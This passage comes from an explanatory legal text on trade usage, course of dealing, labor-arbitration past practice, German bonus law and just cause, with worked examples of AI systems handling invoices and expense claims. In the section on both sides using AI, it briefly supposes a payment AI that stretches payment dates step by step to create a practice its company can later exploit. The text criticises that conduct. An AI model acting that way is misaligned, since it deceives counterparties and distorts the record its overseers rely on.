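| As a course of dealing, if they took place under an earlier contract | $0 if the new contract continued the practice | No fee until day 45 under the new contract |

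Trade usage would have the same effect as a grace period if packaging vendors regularly gave their customers 15 extra days to pay. The company would have to prove this practice, and its own 24 payments to one vendor would not be enough.

The company can reasonably argue for a grace period. Like price protection, a grace period would limit the written term without erasing it, because the vendor could still charge for payments after day 45. But the company has nothing like Shell's internal memo or an island-wide custom, and a vendor may overlook a small fee for many reasons, so waiver seems the better explanation. The company would then owe nothing on this invoice, since it paid before it heard of any change, but it should expect to pay later invoices within 30 days. A no-waiver clause would considerably strengthen the vendor's claim to the $300.

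If the two sides had signed a new contract after the 24 payments, the AI should compare its wording with that of the old contract. A new sentence requiring the vendor to charge the fee from day 31 would suggest that both sides meant to end the practice.

The AI should send the bill to someone in procurement, with the payment history and the relevant terms, rather than automatically pay the $300 fee or refuse it by itself. Although the amount is small, the company's conduct also counts as evidence, and paying without comment would suggest that it accepts the fee. Refusing could be a mistake because the answer may depend on a no-waiver clause or a phone call the AI doesn't know about. The AI could also draft a reply that disputes the charge and asks whether the vendor now wants payment within 30 days.

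Meanwhile, the AI should schedule the next payment for day 30. The bill doesn't expressly demand punctual payment in future, but a court might well treat it as notice. If the company borrows at 8 percent a year, paying $40,000 fifteen days sooner costs about $132, less than half the disputed fee. If another invoice is already 38 days old when the bill arrives, the AI should pay that invoice immediately and record when the bill came.

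### Why past leniency may be poor evidence

All of this assumes that people's conduct reflects what they think their contract requires. The legal scholar Lisa Bernstein challenged that assumption in *Merchant law in a merchant court* (1996), a study of the National Grain and Feed Association, a trade body that has arbitrated disputes between its members since 1896. Its arbitrators do not allow customs or past conduct to change a written contract or the association's trade rules, even though they know the industry and should recognize its customs more easily than a judge would.

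Bernstein's explanation is that traders follow different norms at different times. They make allowances for each other while they want to keep doing business together, but when the relationship is ending, they want an outsider to enforce the written terms. The packaging vendor might accept payment on day 45 from a customer that orders every month, because it values the orders and may need a favor later. If the customer is going bankrupt or moving to a competitor, those reasons disappear, and the vendor will want the fee in the contract.

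On this view, a company can sensibly write a strict term and not enforce it. Its leniency reflects how it treats a good customer and is weak evidence of what the term means. If a court later turns that leniency into a legal right, it applies the norms of a good relationship to a dispute that arose because the relationship broke down. Bernstein expects companies to become less flexible in response. A vendor that might lose the right to enforce its deadline by forgiving late payments has a reason to charge a late fee the first time a customer misses it. The Code's drafters wanted to encourage flexible dealing, so by this argument their rules partly defeat their purpose.

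Shell's files offer some support for Bernstein's approach. In April 1970 another manager wrote that price protection secured "captive-volume sales", a commercial reason for generosity that doesn't require belief in a legal duty. Even the memo about bargaining could describe how to handle a valued customer. But Nanakuli had relied on the practice when it bid on public contracts at fixed prices, and Bernstein's approach would give a company in that position little protection unless it had the promise in writing.

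In a 2001 study of the cotton industry, Bernstein classified 54 percent of the cases that one industry tribunal heard between 1975 and 1996 as clearly involving parties who did not intend to deal with each other again. One mill reported that it would take a merchant to arbitration only for "absolute disregard of a contract or verbal agreement". The 54 percent figure supports the claim that many disputes come at the end of a relationship, but it doesn't show which norms the parties wanted the tribunal to apply.

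According to Gillette (2004), defenders of the Code reply that Bernstein has at most identified some conditions in which relying on custom works badly. The grain trade may be such a case, because its association has already written many customs into detailed trade rules and its arbitrators can ignore unwritten ones with little loss. A company buying packaging or office chairs usually has no such rulebook.

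The law of waiver also answers part of the objection. If a court treats the 24 late payments as a waiver, the vendor loses a $300 fee but can return to the 30-day deadline by giving notice, so it loses fairly little by being lenient. It loses much more if the court decides that the deadline never meant 30 days. Bernstein's argument is therefore strongest against using conduct to show what a term means.

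### Learning from transaction records

An AI trained on payment records could learn that this vendor's deadline is 45 days. That would accurately predict what the vendor will tolerate while relations are good, but it would be a poor guide to what the company owes. Most of the records come from good relationships, so the AI has few examples of how vendors behave when a relationship breaks down. Its predictions are likely to be wrong when the vendor starts enforcing the contract.

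The company can avoid this by storing the contractual due date separately from the usual payment date. It can also record the reason for each departure from the contract, such as an agreed change, a one-off favor or a mistake, and mark the reason as unknown if nobody can explain it. The AI should return to the written terms and alert a person when there are signs that the relationship is changing, such as a notice of termination or a new owner. An AI that sends invoices for a vendor needs similar information, because every fee it fails to charge may weaken the vendor's position.

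The AI should also keep each vendor's history separate. If it has learned from 50 vendors who accepted payment on day 45 without complaint, it might pay a new vendor on day 45 too. But a course of dealing requires earlier conduct between the same two parties, and the other vendors' acceptance falls well short of proving a trade usage.

### When both sides use AI

Suppose the vendor also uses an AI, which records each payment on day 45 and closes the invoice without a fee because of a default setting. Nobody at either company notices for two years. Under section 1-303, a course of performance requires knowledge and an opportunity to object, and it is unclear whether the vendor had that knowledge.

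The company could argue that the vendor chose the software, had every payment date in its records and could have checked them at any time. Elsewhere, the Code defines knowledge as actual knowledge, but it also treats an organization as knowing information that would have reached the responsible person if its internal routines had been reasonably diligent. A vendor that never reviewed its overdue accounts might therefore be treated as having known about the late payments.

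Even then, the payments would be weak evidence of what the contract means. According to the Code's comments, as quoted by the Ninth Circuit, conduct matters because the parties "know best what they have meant". A default setting that nobody thought about doesn't reflect anyone's understanding of the deadline. The company may still have relied on the payment timing, for example by planning its cash flow around payment on day 45. It seems fair to treat the unnoticed payments like a waiver, charging no fees for past payments and returning to the written deadline after notice.

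One side could also create a practice deliberately. A payment AI told to conserve cash could pay on day 33, then day 38, then day 45, and stop lengthening the delay when the vendor's system charged a fee. The company could later present this pattern as an established practice. The Ninth Circuit warned against letting one party use evidence of trade usage to rewrite a contract after the fact, and the same concern applies here.

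A monthly report of repeated departures from the contract would help both companies if someone reads it. Once the vendor's finance manager has seen 24 late payments in a report and done nothing, the vendor can no longer claim it didn't know. The companies could also agree that automated acceptance of a late payment never waives a right, although that would not stop a person from waiving it later.

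Large companies had a version of this problem before they used AI. An abstract in Legal History Blog's *Bernstein on Merchant Law, the UCC, and the Modern Economy* (2013) argues that the Code fits poorly when firms deal with each other through many agents, and that amending its sales rules won't be enough. The agents here are people. A clerk may accept late payments without having read the contract, and the managers who wrote it may never see those payments.

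### Whom the doctrine protects

These rules favor established partners. The company with 24 uneventful payments has a good argument against the $300 fee, while a new customer that pays its first invoice on day 45 under the same contract has almost none. A newcomer can rely on trade usage, but usage can also work against it, as it did when Shell was bound by customs that other suppliers had developed. Charny (1996), in *Illusions of a Spontaneous Order*, adds that where an organized trade writes down its norms, cohesive groups may shape them to benefit their own members at others' expense. A well-established usage may therefore be unfair to outsiders.

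The rules also favor whoever kept records. Nanakuli's vice-president had notes from the meeting at which Shell refused price protection, and some of the best evidence came from Shell's own memos, which came out in the lawsuit. Most disputes over a $300 fee never become lawsuits. Both sides will have the payment dates, but only one may have a note of the call in which the vendor's manager said that payment on day 45 was fine.

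## Past practice in labor arbitration

Past practice is labor arbitration's counterpart to course of dealing. In a workplace with a collective agreement, a long-accepted way of doing things can bind the employer even on a subject the agreement never mentions.

### The common law of the shop

The U.S. Supreme Court's *United Steelworkers of America v. Warrior and Gulf Navigation Company* (1960) is the classic explanation of why labor arbitrators consider past practice. Warrior and Gulf carried steel by barge. Between 1956 and 1958 it cut the unionized workforce at its Alabama terminal from 42 to 23, partly by giving repair work to outside firms, which hired some of the laid-off workers at lower wages. The union filed a grievance, but the company refused to arbitrate because the agreement excluded "matters which are strictly a function of management" from arbitration. The Court sent the dispute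 to arbitration anyway.

Justice Douglas reasoned that a collective agreement is "more than a contract". Most people who dislike a contract can deal with someone else, but an employer and its union usually have to reach an agreement. The document must cover the whole employment relationship and still be short enough to read, so the negotiators leave gaps for the practices of the industry and the workplace to fill. Douglas called the result a "common law" of the plant. He also acknowledged that the negotiators might know many of these practices only "in hazy form", which makes it hard to see how they agreed to them.

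### What counts as a practice

A year later, in *Past Practice and the Administration of Collective Bargaining Agreements*, the arbitrator Richard Mittenthal defined a practice as a way of doing things that people in the workplace have long understood and accepted. He proposed several tests.

A practice must be clear and consistent, so conduct that people depart from as often as they follow does not qualify. It must also be repeated over a long period. One or two instances are too few, but Mittenthal thought no formula could set the right number. Finally, it must be acceptable, meaning that employees and supervisors both know about the conduct and regard it as the correct way to handle the situation. An arbitrator can infer acceptance from long acquiescence, but can hardly do so if employees keep filing grievances about the conduct.

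The circumstances in which a practice arose also limit it. If a way of assigning work developed to meet the needs of the night shift, day workers can't automatically claim it. Suppose one department has always done a certain extra job at overtime rates while the whole plant worked 40 hours a week. The plant then drops to 32 hours, and the employer divides the job among several departments to spread the work. Mittenthal would allow this unless the union could show that the practice was meant to reserve the job for that department.

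He also distinguished a practice from its results. In one example, a plant had two crews of electricians and gave overtime to whichever crew was already on the job. Over the years the two crews received about the same amount, but nobody had adopted a rule of equal overtime. An AI searching payroll data for patterns could easily report such a rule.

### Four uses of past practice

Mittenthal's example of clarifying ambiguous wording depends on the meaning of "day", as the meal claim does. An agreement pays a premium for "any work over eight hours in a day". An employee works from 8 a.m. to 4 p.m. on Monday and, at a supervisor's request, from 6 a.m. to 2 p.m. on Tuesday. If "day" means a calendar day, he has worked eight hours each day and earns no premium. If it means the 24 hours from the start of his regular shift, the first two hours on Tuesday count towards Monday, and he earns the premium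 for them. An arbitrator would look at what the plant had paid in similar cases. Mittenthal thought this was the best evidence of what the words meant to the people who wrote them, and relying on it also kept arbitrators from imposing their own views.

An AI could do the same with the meal policy. If the company had applied a separate $60 limit to each date on 80 earlier overnight trips, that would be good evidence for paying the full $95.

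Arbitrators can also use past practice to interpret general wording, such as "circumstances beyond the employer's control" or "just cause". For example, an employer that has long tolerated slight lateness may lack just cause to punish it without warning.

Using practice to amend clear wording is more controversial. The arbitrator Benjamin Aaron imagined an agreement that applied seniority "only" to promotions, downgrading, layoffs and transfers, and an employer that had also assigned overtime by seniority for five years. Aaron would enforce the practice if the negotiators had never considered overtime, perhaps because they copied the clause from another agreement. Mittenthal accepted this only if the evidence showed that both sides had in effect agreed to the change. The practice would then be evidence of an amendment, and the amendment would bind them.

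In a published reply, the economist John Hogan warned against giving such cases too much weight. A company may overlook a breach to keep good relations, and a union may let one pass because arbitration is expensive. Hogan thought neither should normally lose its rights under the agreement for doing so.

Finally, a practice can become a separate condition of work even if the agreement doesn't mention it. Arbitrators used this theory to stop employers from withdrawing paid lunch periods, free milk and cheap home electricity. They presumed that the negotiators knew about these benefits and signed the agreement assuming they would continue. Harry Shulman, who decided disputes between Ford and the United Automobile Workers, doubted that employers and unions generally shared this assumption. He suspected that many agreements would never be signed if one side insisted on a clause preserving every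 existing practice.

### Present ways and prescribed ways

In a 1952 Ford decision, Shulman proposed a narrower test. If a practice rests on mutual agreement, the employer needs the union's consent to change it. But many practices arise by accident or because managers find them convenient, without any thought of a commitment. Shulman called these "merely present ways, not prescribed ways, of doing things", and he allowed managers to change them freely. Otherwise, he argued, two sides that had carefully negotiated the details of an agreement might unknowingly bind themselves to more important obligations outside it.

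Mittenthal adopted Shulman's test, under which a practice becomes a separate condition of work only if there is mutuality, meaning that employer and employees have both accepted it. The test is hard to apply because this acceptance can be implied. In *The Ever-Present Past*, Mittenthal (1994) supposed that arbitrators would infer mutuality for a long-standing paid lunch period but not for an 8 a.m. start, and would disagree about a yearly Thanksgiving turkey. He conceded that arbitrators' own ideas about employee benefits and management functions influence their answers. The test therefore leaves more to the arbitrator's judgment than it first appears to, and it would leave as much to an AI's.

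Silence is especially hard to interpret. Alex Elson, a lawyer who also replied to the 1961 paper, listed explanations unions had given arbitrators for their silence: the union was weak in its early years, employees were afraid to file grievances, or the shop steward, who represents union members in a department, didn't know about the problem. Employers gave similar explanations, such as that a foreman had gone along with a practice without telling his superiors. A union may also leave a bad practice alone during negotiations because the employer would want a concession for ending it.

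### How a practice ends

How an employer can end a practice depends on what the practice does.

| Type of practice | What the employer must do to end it |
|---|---|
| A management choice that lacks mutuality | Decide to change it |
| A separate condition of work | Tell the union, while negotiating the next agreement, that it no longer consents |
| An interpretation of an ambiguous clause | Change the clause or obtain the union's consent |
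| An agreed amendment of clear wording | Obtain the union's consent |

If the employer withdraws its consent to a past practice that is a separate condition of employment, the union loses the benefit unless it negotiates it into the new agreement. Withdrawing consent does not affect a practice that explains an ambiguous clause, because the arbitrator still has to interpret the clause.

A practice may also lapse when the reason for it disappears. Mittenthal gave the example of crane operators who handled very hot materials and got extra breaks. An operator whose cab now has air conditioning may lose the breaks if they were given for the heat, but keeps them if they were given for the concentration the job demands. An AI that finds ten years of breaks in the records therefore also needs to find out why they were given.

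### Why practice counts for less today

By 1994, Mittenthal thought past practice had lost much of its importance. Agreements had grown from 30 pages to 100, or from 50 to 200, and many old practices had become written rules. Employers had also negotiated clauses to keep arbitrators from implying new obligations. In one agreement, a car-parts maker and its union declared all unwritten practices "abolished, null and void".

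Arbitrators had changed too. In 1961 Mittenthal had expected practice to prevail over clear wording if both sides had accepted it, but in his second paper he reported that most arbitrators would follow the clear wording even in that case. Lankford observes in *The Two Sources of Past Practice* that people quote the second paper far less often than the first. This is a problem for a language model, because its training data probably repeat the 1961 analysis much more often than the correction.

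A guide by POAM, a Michigan police union, also says that most arbitrators won't let past practice contradict the contract's text. It adds that even when an agreement has a clause abolishing old practices, new ones can arise during its term. An AI that finds such a clause should therefore still look for newer practices.

The U.S. Supreme Court took a related step in *M&G Polymers v. Tackett* (2015), a dispute about retirees' health insurance. A collective agreement at a West Virginia polyester plant provided that certain retirees "will receive a full Company contribution" towards the cost of their insurance. After the agreement expired, the company began charging them for it. A federal appeals court ruled for the retirees, relying on its view that employers and unions generally intend such benefits to last for life.

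The justices unanimously rejected this reasoning. A court may consider the customs of an industry, but the parties have to prove them with evidence. The appeals court had relied on its own assumptions and applied them to car makers, electronics companies and steel companies alike. The justices also noted that obligations ordinarily end when the agreement does, although Justice Ginsburg and three colleagues added that implied terms could still extend them.

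A language model could easily repeat the appeals court's mistake, since the models Arbel and Hoffman tested filled gaps largely from general knowledge of similar deals. If a model reports that employers "usually" allow a grace period for expenses, it is relying on a custom nobody has proved. The AI should be able to list the payments in this company's records that support any practice it relies on.

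### Repeated bonuses in Germany

German law reaches similar results through individual employment contracts. In *10 AZR 116/22* (2023), Germany's Federal Labor Court (Bundesarbeitsgericht) considered a company with seven employees that had paid one man a Christmas bonus every year since he joined in 2003. The company stopped paying the bonus after he fell ill in December 2017 and stayed off work. The payslips in evidence had labeled the bonus "voluntary".

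The court restated the rule that an employer who pays the whole workforce an annual bonus at least three times without reservation must normally continue paying it, unless special circumstances indicate otherwise. The obligation depends on how employees had to understand the payments in good faith, even if the employer never meant to commit itself. Employees could learn from the word "voluntary" only that no statute, collective agreement or works agreement required the bonus.

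It was also unclear whether the bonus rewarded only that year's work or loyalty to the company as well. The judges treated the practice as a standard contract term and resolved the doubt against the employer, as they would with ambiguous wording. The employee received €950, the amount a lower court had set, for each of the three years he had been ill.

Employers can't easily avoid this rule with a general disclaimer. The law firm SKW Schwarz describes a case in which the contract stated that bonuses created no future claim, even after repeated payments. The employer paid holiday and Christmas bonuses from 2015 to 2019, and the court held that it owed them for 2020 too.

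Making a payment three times does not always bind an employer to continue it. In *10 AZR 19/04* (2004), a dispute about payments for long service, the Bundesarbeitsgericht said that no single number applies to every benefit and found too few earlier payments to bind the employer. Late expense claims also differ from a yearly bonus for everyone, so paying three late claims would not automatically create a right to payment of a fourth.

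### A procedure for reading records

Mittenthal ended his 1961 paper by doubting that a computer could ever match arbitrators' judgment in complex grievances. An AI can still do much of the preparation. His tests suggest the following order of work:

1. Identify what the practice would do to the text. If it would contradict clear wording, send the question to a person.
2. Collect all comparable cases, including refusals, with the date, department, decision-maker and reason for each.
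3. Check for consistency among people in the same circumstances before combining groups.
4. Look for evidence that managers and employees knew about the conduct and regarded it as correct.
5. Describe the practice no more broadly than the cases allow. Payments up to day 45 do not support a claim filed on day 60.
6. Check whether a clause has abolished the practice, the employer has properly ended it, or its original reason has gone.

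The fourth step matters most when a practice would create a separate condition of work. In 1994, Mittenthal wrote that arbitrators need not find mutuality when a practice only clarifies ambiguous wording or adds detail to general wording.

### 412 late claims

Suppose the company in the meal claim has a union, and the meal rule is part of its collective agreement. The AI finds 412 late expense claims from the past three years, all filed by day 45. The company paid 398 of them (97 percent), which looks like a firm practice. The AI then separates the claims by department.

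| Department | Late claims | Paid | Refused | Share paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field service | 371 | 371 | 0 | 100% |
| All others | 41 | 27 | 14 | 66% |
| Whole company | 412 | 398 | 14 | 97% |

The 97 percent figure is high mostly because field service files so many late claims. If that department had filed 41 instead of 371, and the company had paid them all, the overall figure would have been 83 percent, with no change in how anyone treated late claims.

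Mittenthal explained why plant size matters for mutuality. In a plant with 50 workers, the managers and union officials who administer the agreement probably know about most practices. In a plant with 5,000, a department may have a practice they have never heard of. He concluded that mutuality must be "coextensive with the breadth" of the practice. People in one department can't commit the whole plant, so a claim to a plant-wide practice requires that plant-wide representatives knew or should have known about it.

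Field service could therefore have a practice of its own. Its recorded payments were consistent and repeated, and mutuality is plausible if the department's manager and shop steward both knew that late claims were routinely paid. Outside field service, an employee who filed late had roughly a two in three chance of payment, which is too uncertain to count as accepted practice. She can't rely on the field service payments, because nobody with authority over the whole company had accepted them as a general rule.

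A German case, the Bundesarbeitsgericht's *1 AZR 120/24* (2025), also concerned a benefit limited to one part of a business. A transport company had for many years given its workshop staff a paid 15-minute breakfast break. It ended the break through an agreement with its works council, and an employee sued to have 184.5 hours credited for the breaks he had missed. The court held that the part of the works council agreement ending the break was invalid because the subject belonged to the collective agreement. It sent the case back for a lower court to decide whether a binding practice existed in the workshop.

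The AI should still check why the company refused the 14 claims. If all of them lacked receipts, the other departments may have consistently paid every late claim that was otherwise in order. Mittenthal made the same point about discipline, where penalties that look inconsistent may reflect real differences between the cases. But if similar claims were paid or refused depending on who was on duty in the finance team, there is no established practice.

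If the employee with the $95 claim works in field service, she has a good case for payment even though she filed on day 40. She doesn't need to argue that "30 days" means 45, because the policy doesn't say what happens to late claims and her department's practice can fill that gap. If she works elsewhere, the AI should treat the practice as unproven and send the claim to a person.

She might reasonably object that the company treats a colleague better under the same sentence. That is a good reason for the company and the union to agree on one rule for everybody, but it doesn't make field service's practice binding across the company.

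### What complete records leave out

Shulman complained that an inquiry into past practice usually led into a "bog of contradictions, fragments, doubts, and one-sided views". Union witnesses and supervisors each remembered the occasions that helped their own side. According to Mittenthal, employers seldom kept the relevant records for long, and organizing those that survived could be costly. An expense system with three years of dated decisions solves much of this problem.

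A record of approved late claims doesn't show whether anyone accepted the practice. An approval could mean that the manager thought late claims were valid, felt sorry for the employee, or clicked through a long list without checking each claim. Better evidence would be a message telling staff that claims up to day 45 are fine, a grievance settled on that basis, or a steward's note of a conversation with the manager.

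The records also leave out people who never filed. An employee who found a receipt on day 35 and believed the written deadline would have thrown it away. If many of her colleagues did the same, the 97 percent describes only those who expected leniency or took a chance. The AI can't see these missing claims in the payment data, so somebody would have to ask employees what they thought the rule was.

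### When the AI's own decisions become the practice

The records become less reliable once an AI starts adding to them. Two companies with identical histories could end up with opposite rules because of one early guess by the AI. Suppose a company lets its AI decide late claims outside field service, and the AI treats the 66 percent as a reason to pay. Over the next year it approves 200 late claims. The share paid rises to 227 of 241, or 94 percent, and the AI can cite a strong practice of paying. If it had read the deadline strictly and refused all 200, the share would have fallen to 11 percent, and it could cite a strong practice of refusing.

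Arbitrators follow past practice mainly because the parties' own conduct can replace the arbitrator's opinion. An AI that follows its own earlier decisions loses this benefit because it is relying on its own opinion again, and 200 approvals may amount to a single judgment copied 200 times. An agent that considers earlier decisions, as Ramp's does, therefore needs a record of who made them.

The company can label every decision as human or automated and exclude the automated ones when it looks for a practice. It could still count automated decisions that a person with authority actually reviewed, but a manager who approves the AI's recommendations in bulk adds very little evidence of one.

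The company may still be bound by these decisions even if the AI doesn't use them as evidence. Employees see the payments, not the software's reasoning, and may come to expect them. The German test depends on how employees had to understand the employer's conduct, so a German employer could find it hard to argue that nobody at the company had meant to pay. The finance team should therefore review the AI's pattern of approvals every few months and either adopt it as a rule or announce a change.

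### Habits that shouldn't become rules

A consistent practice may also be a bad one. The steel industry's agreements expressly preserved "local working conditions". If a supervisor wrongly estimated that a machine needed five operators and the crew of five became established, the employer could not cut it to four merely because it later discovered the mistake. The employer generally needed a change in the equipment or process to reduce the crew. This rule protected the fifth worker's job, but it also gave employers a reason to be suspicious of any informal arrangement.

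Some past practices are illegal. Suppose warehouse staff have spent 15 minutes setting up before they clock in for ten years. The practice is clear, and nobody has complained. But American wage law generally requires employers to pay for work they require, and employees can't waive that right by going along with the practice. Over 230 shifts, each worker loses 57.5 hours' pay. An AI that answers "setup time is unpaid here" describes the practice correctly, but its advice is unlawful.

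Dividing the records by group protects against the misleading 97 percent, but it can also hide unfair habits. If managers have always paid late claims from full-time staff and refused them from part-time staff, an AI that divides the records this way will find two consistent practices. The AI should therefore check whether there is a good reason to treat the groups differently. Field service staff may have one, since they may spend weeks at remote sites without a chance to file. Part-time status doesn't justify refusing late claims, because part-time staff need their money no less than full-time staff do.

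The steel agreements made a practice binding only if it gave employees a benefit beyond the written terms. An employer's AI could adopt a similar rule and never use an unwritten practice to reduce what the policy provides. This rule works well for expenses but less well for benefits such as the choice of holiday shifts, where one employee's gain is another's loss.

### What remains without a union

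Most of the theory depends on collective bargaining. Arbitrators infer that both sides consented to a practice because they negotiated an agreement without objecting to the practice, and the next negotiation gives each side a chance to withdraw. A non-union handbook isn't negotiated. The employees have no steward whose knowledge could count as theirs, and they usually can't take a dispute to an arbitrator. An American employer with a valid disclaimer can often end a benefit just by announcing the change.

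In a U.S. workplace without a union, an unwritten practice is therefore unlikely to become a separate condition of work, and even less likely to override clear text. Practice can still help interpret unclear words, because that use doesn't require mutuality. But, as with other records that staff never see, the company should be able to cite a practice against an employee only if she could have known about it.

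The German cases show that a practice can bind an employer without collective bargaining. An American company could adopt part of that approach by instructing its AI to honor a consistent practice until the company gives notice of a change, and then to apply the change only to later trips. If the employee with the $95 claim works in field service, the AI would pay her, and the company could still enforce the 30-day deadline on trips booked after it announces the change.

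She would also need to know that the practice exists. A union can compare grievances from a whole department, while an employee on her own knows only about her own claims and perhaps those of a few colleagues. Before refusing a late claim, the AI could tell her how many similar claims the company had paid and refused in her department, without naming anyone.

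## Just cause and fair notice of work rules

The doctrines covered so far help a reader decide what a rule means. Just cause limits how an employer can punish someone who breaks the rule. It requires a fair and sufficient reason for the penalty and, normally, fair notice of the rule.

An at-will employer can dismiss a warehouse worker for being two minutes late, or without giving any explanation, as long as its motive isn't one the law forbids, such as the worker's race or union activity. A worker who suspects a forbidden motive generally has to prove it. Under a just-cause standard, the employer has to prove that the worker was late and that the lateness justified the penalty.

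### Who has just-cause protection

Most American union members can be disciplined only for just cause. *The Conventional Wisdom of Discharge Arbitration Outcomes and Remedies* (Bognanno, Booth and colleagues, 2014) cites a 1995 survey in which 92 percent of collective agreements required "cause" or "just cause" for discipline. Arbitrators and courts have also read the requirement into agreements that omit it. Statutes give similar protection to many public employees, including tenured teachers and most career civil servants.

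In July 2021, New York City gave fast-food workers just-cause protection, which few other private-sector workers have. Under the New York City Administrative Code's *Prohibition on wrongful discharge*, a fast-food employer needs just cause or a genuine economic reason to dismiss someone who has finished probation. The employer must explain the dismissal in writing within five days and cannot later rely on reasons it left out, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Two Upcoming NYC Laws Severely Impact Fast Food Employee Discharge* (2021). Cozen O'Connor's *A Fast Food Employer's Guide to NYC's Recently Upheld Wrongful Discharge Law* reports that a federal court has upheld the law.

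The New York City Comptroller's *Open for Business* found fewer arbitrary dismissals and no fall in fast-food jobs or outlets since the law took effect. The comparison starts when restaurants were still recovering from the pandemic, so jobs might have grown faster without the law. Workers on delivery apps may get more limited protection. Lebowitz (2026), in *Mamdani Administration Battling Yet Another Suit By Delivery Apps Fighting Worker Protections*, reports that Uber, Instacart and Amazon are suing the city over a law that would require them to be more transparent when they remove workers from their platforms.

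### Seven questions about a wire cleaner

Collective agreements rarely define just cause, so arbitrators have had to work out what it requires. The best-known attempt is *Enterprise Wire Co* (Daugherty, 1966), an award about a man identified only as X, who had worked at a wire factory for just under six months. His job was to clean coils of wire rod in acid and then tag them with their size, their composition and the machine they should go to next. Missing tags delayed production and could lead to customers getting the wrong wire.

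X had served two one-day suspensions for unreported absences. In his last week, managers spoke to him four times about missing or incomplete tags. On the final evening, the assistant superintendent told him he would lose his job if his coils lacked identification the next morning. The company dismissed him, and his union took the case to arbitration.

The agreement required "proper cause" without explaining it. Daugherty therefore applied seven questions, which he believed summarized what arbitrators had decided over the years:

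1. Did the company warn the employee of the possible disciplinary consequences of the conduct?
2. Was the rule or order reasonably related to running the business and to the performance the company could expect?
3. Did the company try to find out whether the employee had broken the rule before it imposed discipline?
4. Was that investigation fair and objective?
5. Did the manager who decided the case have substantial evidence of guilt?
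6. Has the company applied its rules and penalties evenhandedly?
7. Was the penalty reasonably related to the seriousness of the offense and the employee's record?

According to Daugherty, a single "no" normally means the employer lacked just cause. If the "no" is weak and the other answers are strong, an arbitrator may reduce the penalty instead of canceling it, for example by reinstating the employee without back pay.

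X lost on all seven questions. Daugherty found the fifth crucial because the evidence conflicted. X testified that he had tagged all his coils. A foreman had checked some of the tags each evening and found them in order, but stopped an hour before the end of X's shift. Nobody looked again until morning, and the company conceded that the tags could have come off in the meantime. Daugherty concluded that he could not determine who was right, so he asked only whether the plant manager had reasonable grounds for believing the supervisors. He decided that the manager did.

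### Criticism of the seven tests

*Arbitral Discretion* (Dunsford, 1989) traces this approach to the railroads. Daugherty had worked as a referee for the National Railroad Adjustment Board, where he heard no witnesses and reviewed the facts from the railroad's own investigation. A referee in that position can hardly establish what happened, so it makes sense to insist on a thorough investigation by the employer and then ask whether the employer's conclusion was reasonable.

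In most other private industries, arbitrators hear the witnesses and decide the facts themselves. Dunsford, a law professor and former president of the National Academy of Arbitrators, called the tests "misleading in substance and distracting in application" as a guide to those cases. The dispute over the tags supports this criticism. X and the company's witnesses all testified at the hearing, but Daugherty deferred to the plant manager's view of whom to believe.

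Dunsford also objected that three of the seven questions concern the employer's investigation. In a 1964 award, Daugherty reinstated a machine operator who had damaged metal drum tops with a mallet and then kicked a drum. The man's record would have supported dismissal, but the foreman had fired him on the spot without investigating. Arbitrators disagreed sharply about whether failure to investigate should overturn a penalty, so Daugherty was wrong to present his view as their shared opinion.

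Unions embraced the tests at first, but Labor Notes' *Time to Update the Union Handbook on 'Just Cause'* argues that the tests serve unions badly. Its author, the union lawyer Robert Schwartz, points out that the tests omit progressive discipline, in which penalties start mild and increase with repeat offenses, and mitigating circumstances, such as poor training or provocation. This criticism is slightly unfair, since the seventh question covers the employee's record. But Daugherty's notes leave leniency mostly to the employer, even when a long-serving employee with a clean record is drunk at work once.

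Schwartz also writes that no published award seems to have reinstated a dismissed employee solely because of a poor investigation. Daugherty's 1964 award appears to have done so, but he invented the tests, so this one award doesn't show that other arbitrators follow them.

The case for keeping the tests is mainly practical. Adolph Koven and Susan Smith, who organized a textbook around them, found the tests comprehensive and useful. Daugherty hoped they would discourage arbitrators from following their sympathies, though he warned in 1972 that no formula would let a "computer" produce the right answer.

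The just cause questions seem most useful as a checklist for an employer that has not yet decided what to do. Somebody needs to investigate at that stage, and Dunsford accepted that the questions about investigation describe sound personnel policy. He objected to arbitrators who cancel a penalty because the employer skipped a step, even if the evidence at the hearing proves the offense.

### How arbitrators decided 2,055 cases

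Cooper, Bognanno and Befort of the University of Minnesota collected 2,055 Minnesota decisions made by 81 arbitrators from 1982 to 2005 for *How and Why Labor Arbitrators Decide Discipline and Discharge Cases*. Law students recorded 36 details of each case, including the offense, the outcome and the arbitrator's reasons. Arbitrators on the state's list have to file their decisions with a state agency, so the sample includes many unpublished ones. Private employers and unions can refuse to have a decision filed, so public employees are probably over-represented.

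The arbitrators upheld the employer's penalty in 49.7 percent of the cases, reduced it in 28.8 percent, and found no just cause for any discipline in 21.5 percent. In 454 decisions they reduced the penalty because of at least one mitigating factor, and many decisions cited several.

| Reason for reducing the penalty | Share of the 454 decisions |
|---|---|
| Penalty too severe for the offense | 34% |
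| Good work record | 33% |
| No progressive discipline | 27% |
| Length of service | 23% |
| No serious harm | 14% |
| Employee acted in good faith | 13% |
| Rehabilitation, for example from addiction | 11% |
| Provocation | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

The list has no category for lack of notice, so the study cannot show how often it changed a penalty. Lack of progressive discipline overlaps with lack of notice, because an employer that skips the early steps also skips the warnings that come with them. Some of the cases that employees won outright may also have involved lack of notice.

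The results for "last-chance agreements" offer indirect evidence that notice matters. Under such an agreement, an employer takes back a dismissed employee on the understanding that another offense will end the job. Arbitrators upheld the penalty for 71 percent of employees on these agreements and 48 percent of the others. Employees on the agreements knew exactly what they were risking, but they had also been in serious trouble before, and the agreements often limit what an arbitrator can review. Notice may therefore explain only part of the difference.

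Arbitrators explicitly used Daugherty's seven tests in 8.6 percent of the cases. Bognanno and colleagues later analyzed the 1,432 dismissals separately and found that using the tests had no significant effect on who won. The researchers counted only decisions that applied the tests as a set, so the 8.6 percent would exclude a case in which the arbitrator asked whether the employee knew the rule but did not mention Daugherty.

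The reasons arbitrators give may not fully explain their decisions either. They often cited length of service when they reduced a penalty, but it had no clear effect on the outcome of dismissal cases in the later analysis. That analysis could not account for job performance or earlier offenses, and these factors may have hidden an effect.

A reduced penalty can still be severe. In 240 cases, arbitrators reinstated a dismissed employee without back pay, in effect an unpaid suspension that cost the employee nearly nine months' wages on average. Cooper and colleagues estimate that employers' suspensions typically lasted about a week. Few employees who read a handbook would expect a nine-month suspension, so they may have had no warning of the arbitrator's penalty.

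### What fair notice requires

Daugherty's critics mostly did not dispute fair notice. Dunsford found the requirement unexceptional, and Schwartz put it first in a replacement list of seven principles. Fair notice has several parts, and an employer can satisfy some without the others.

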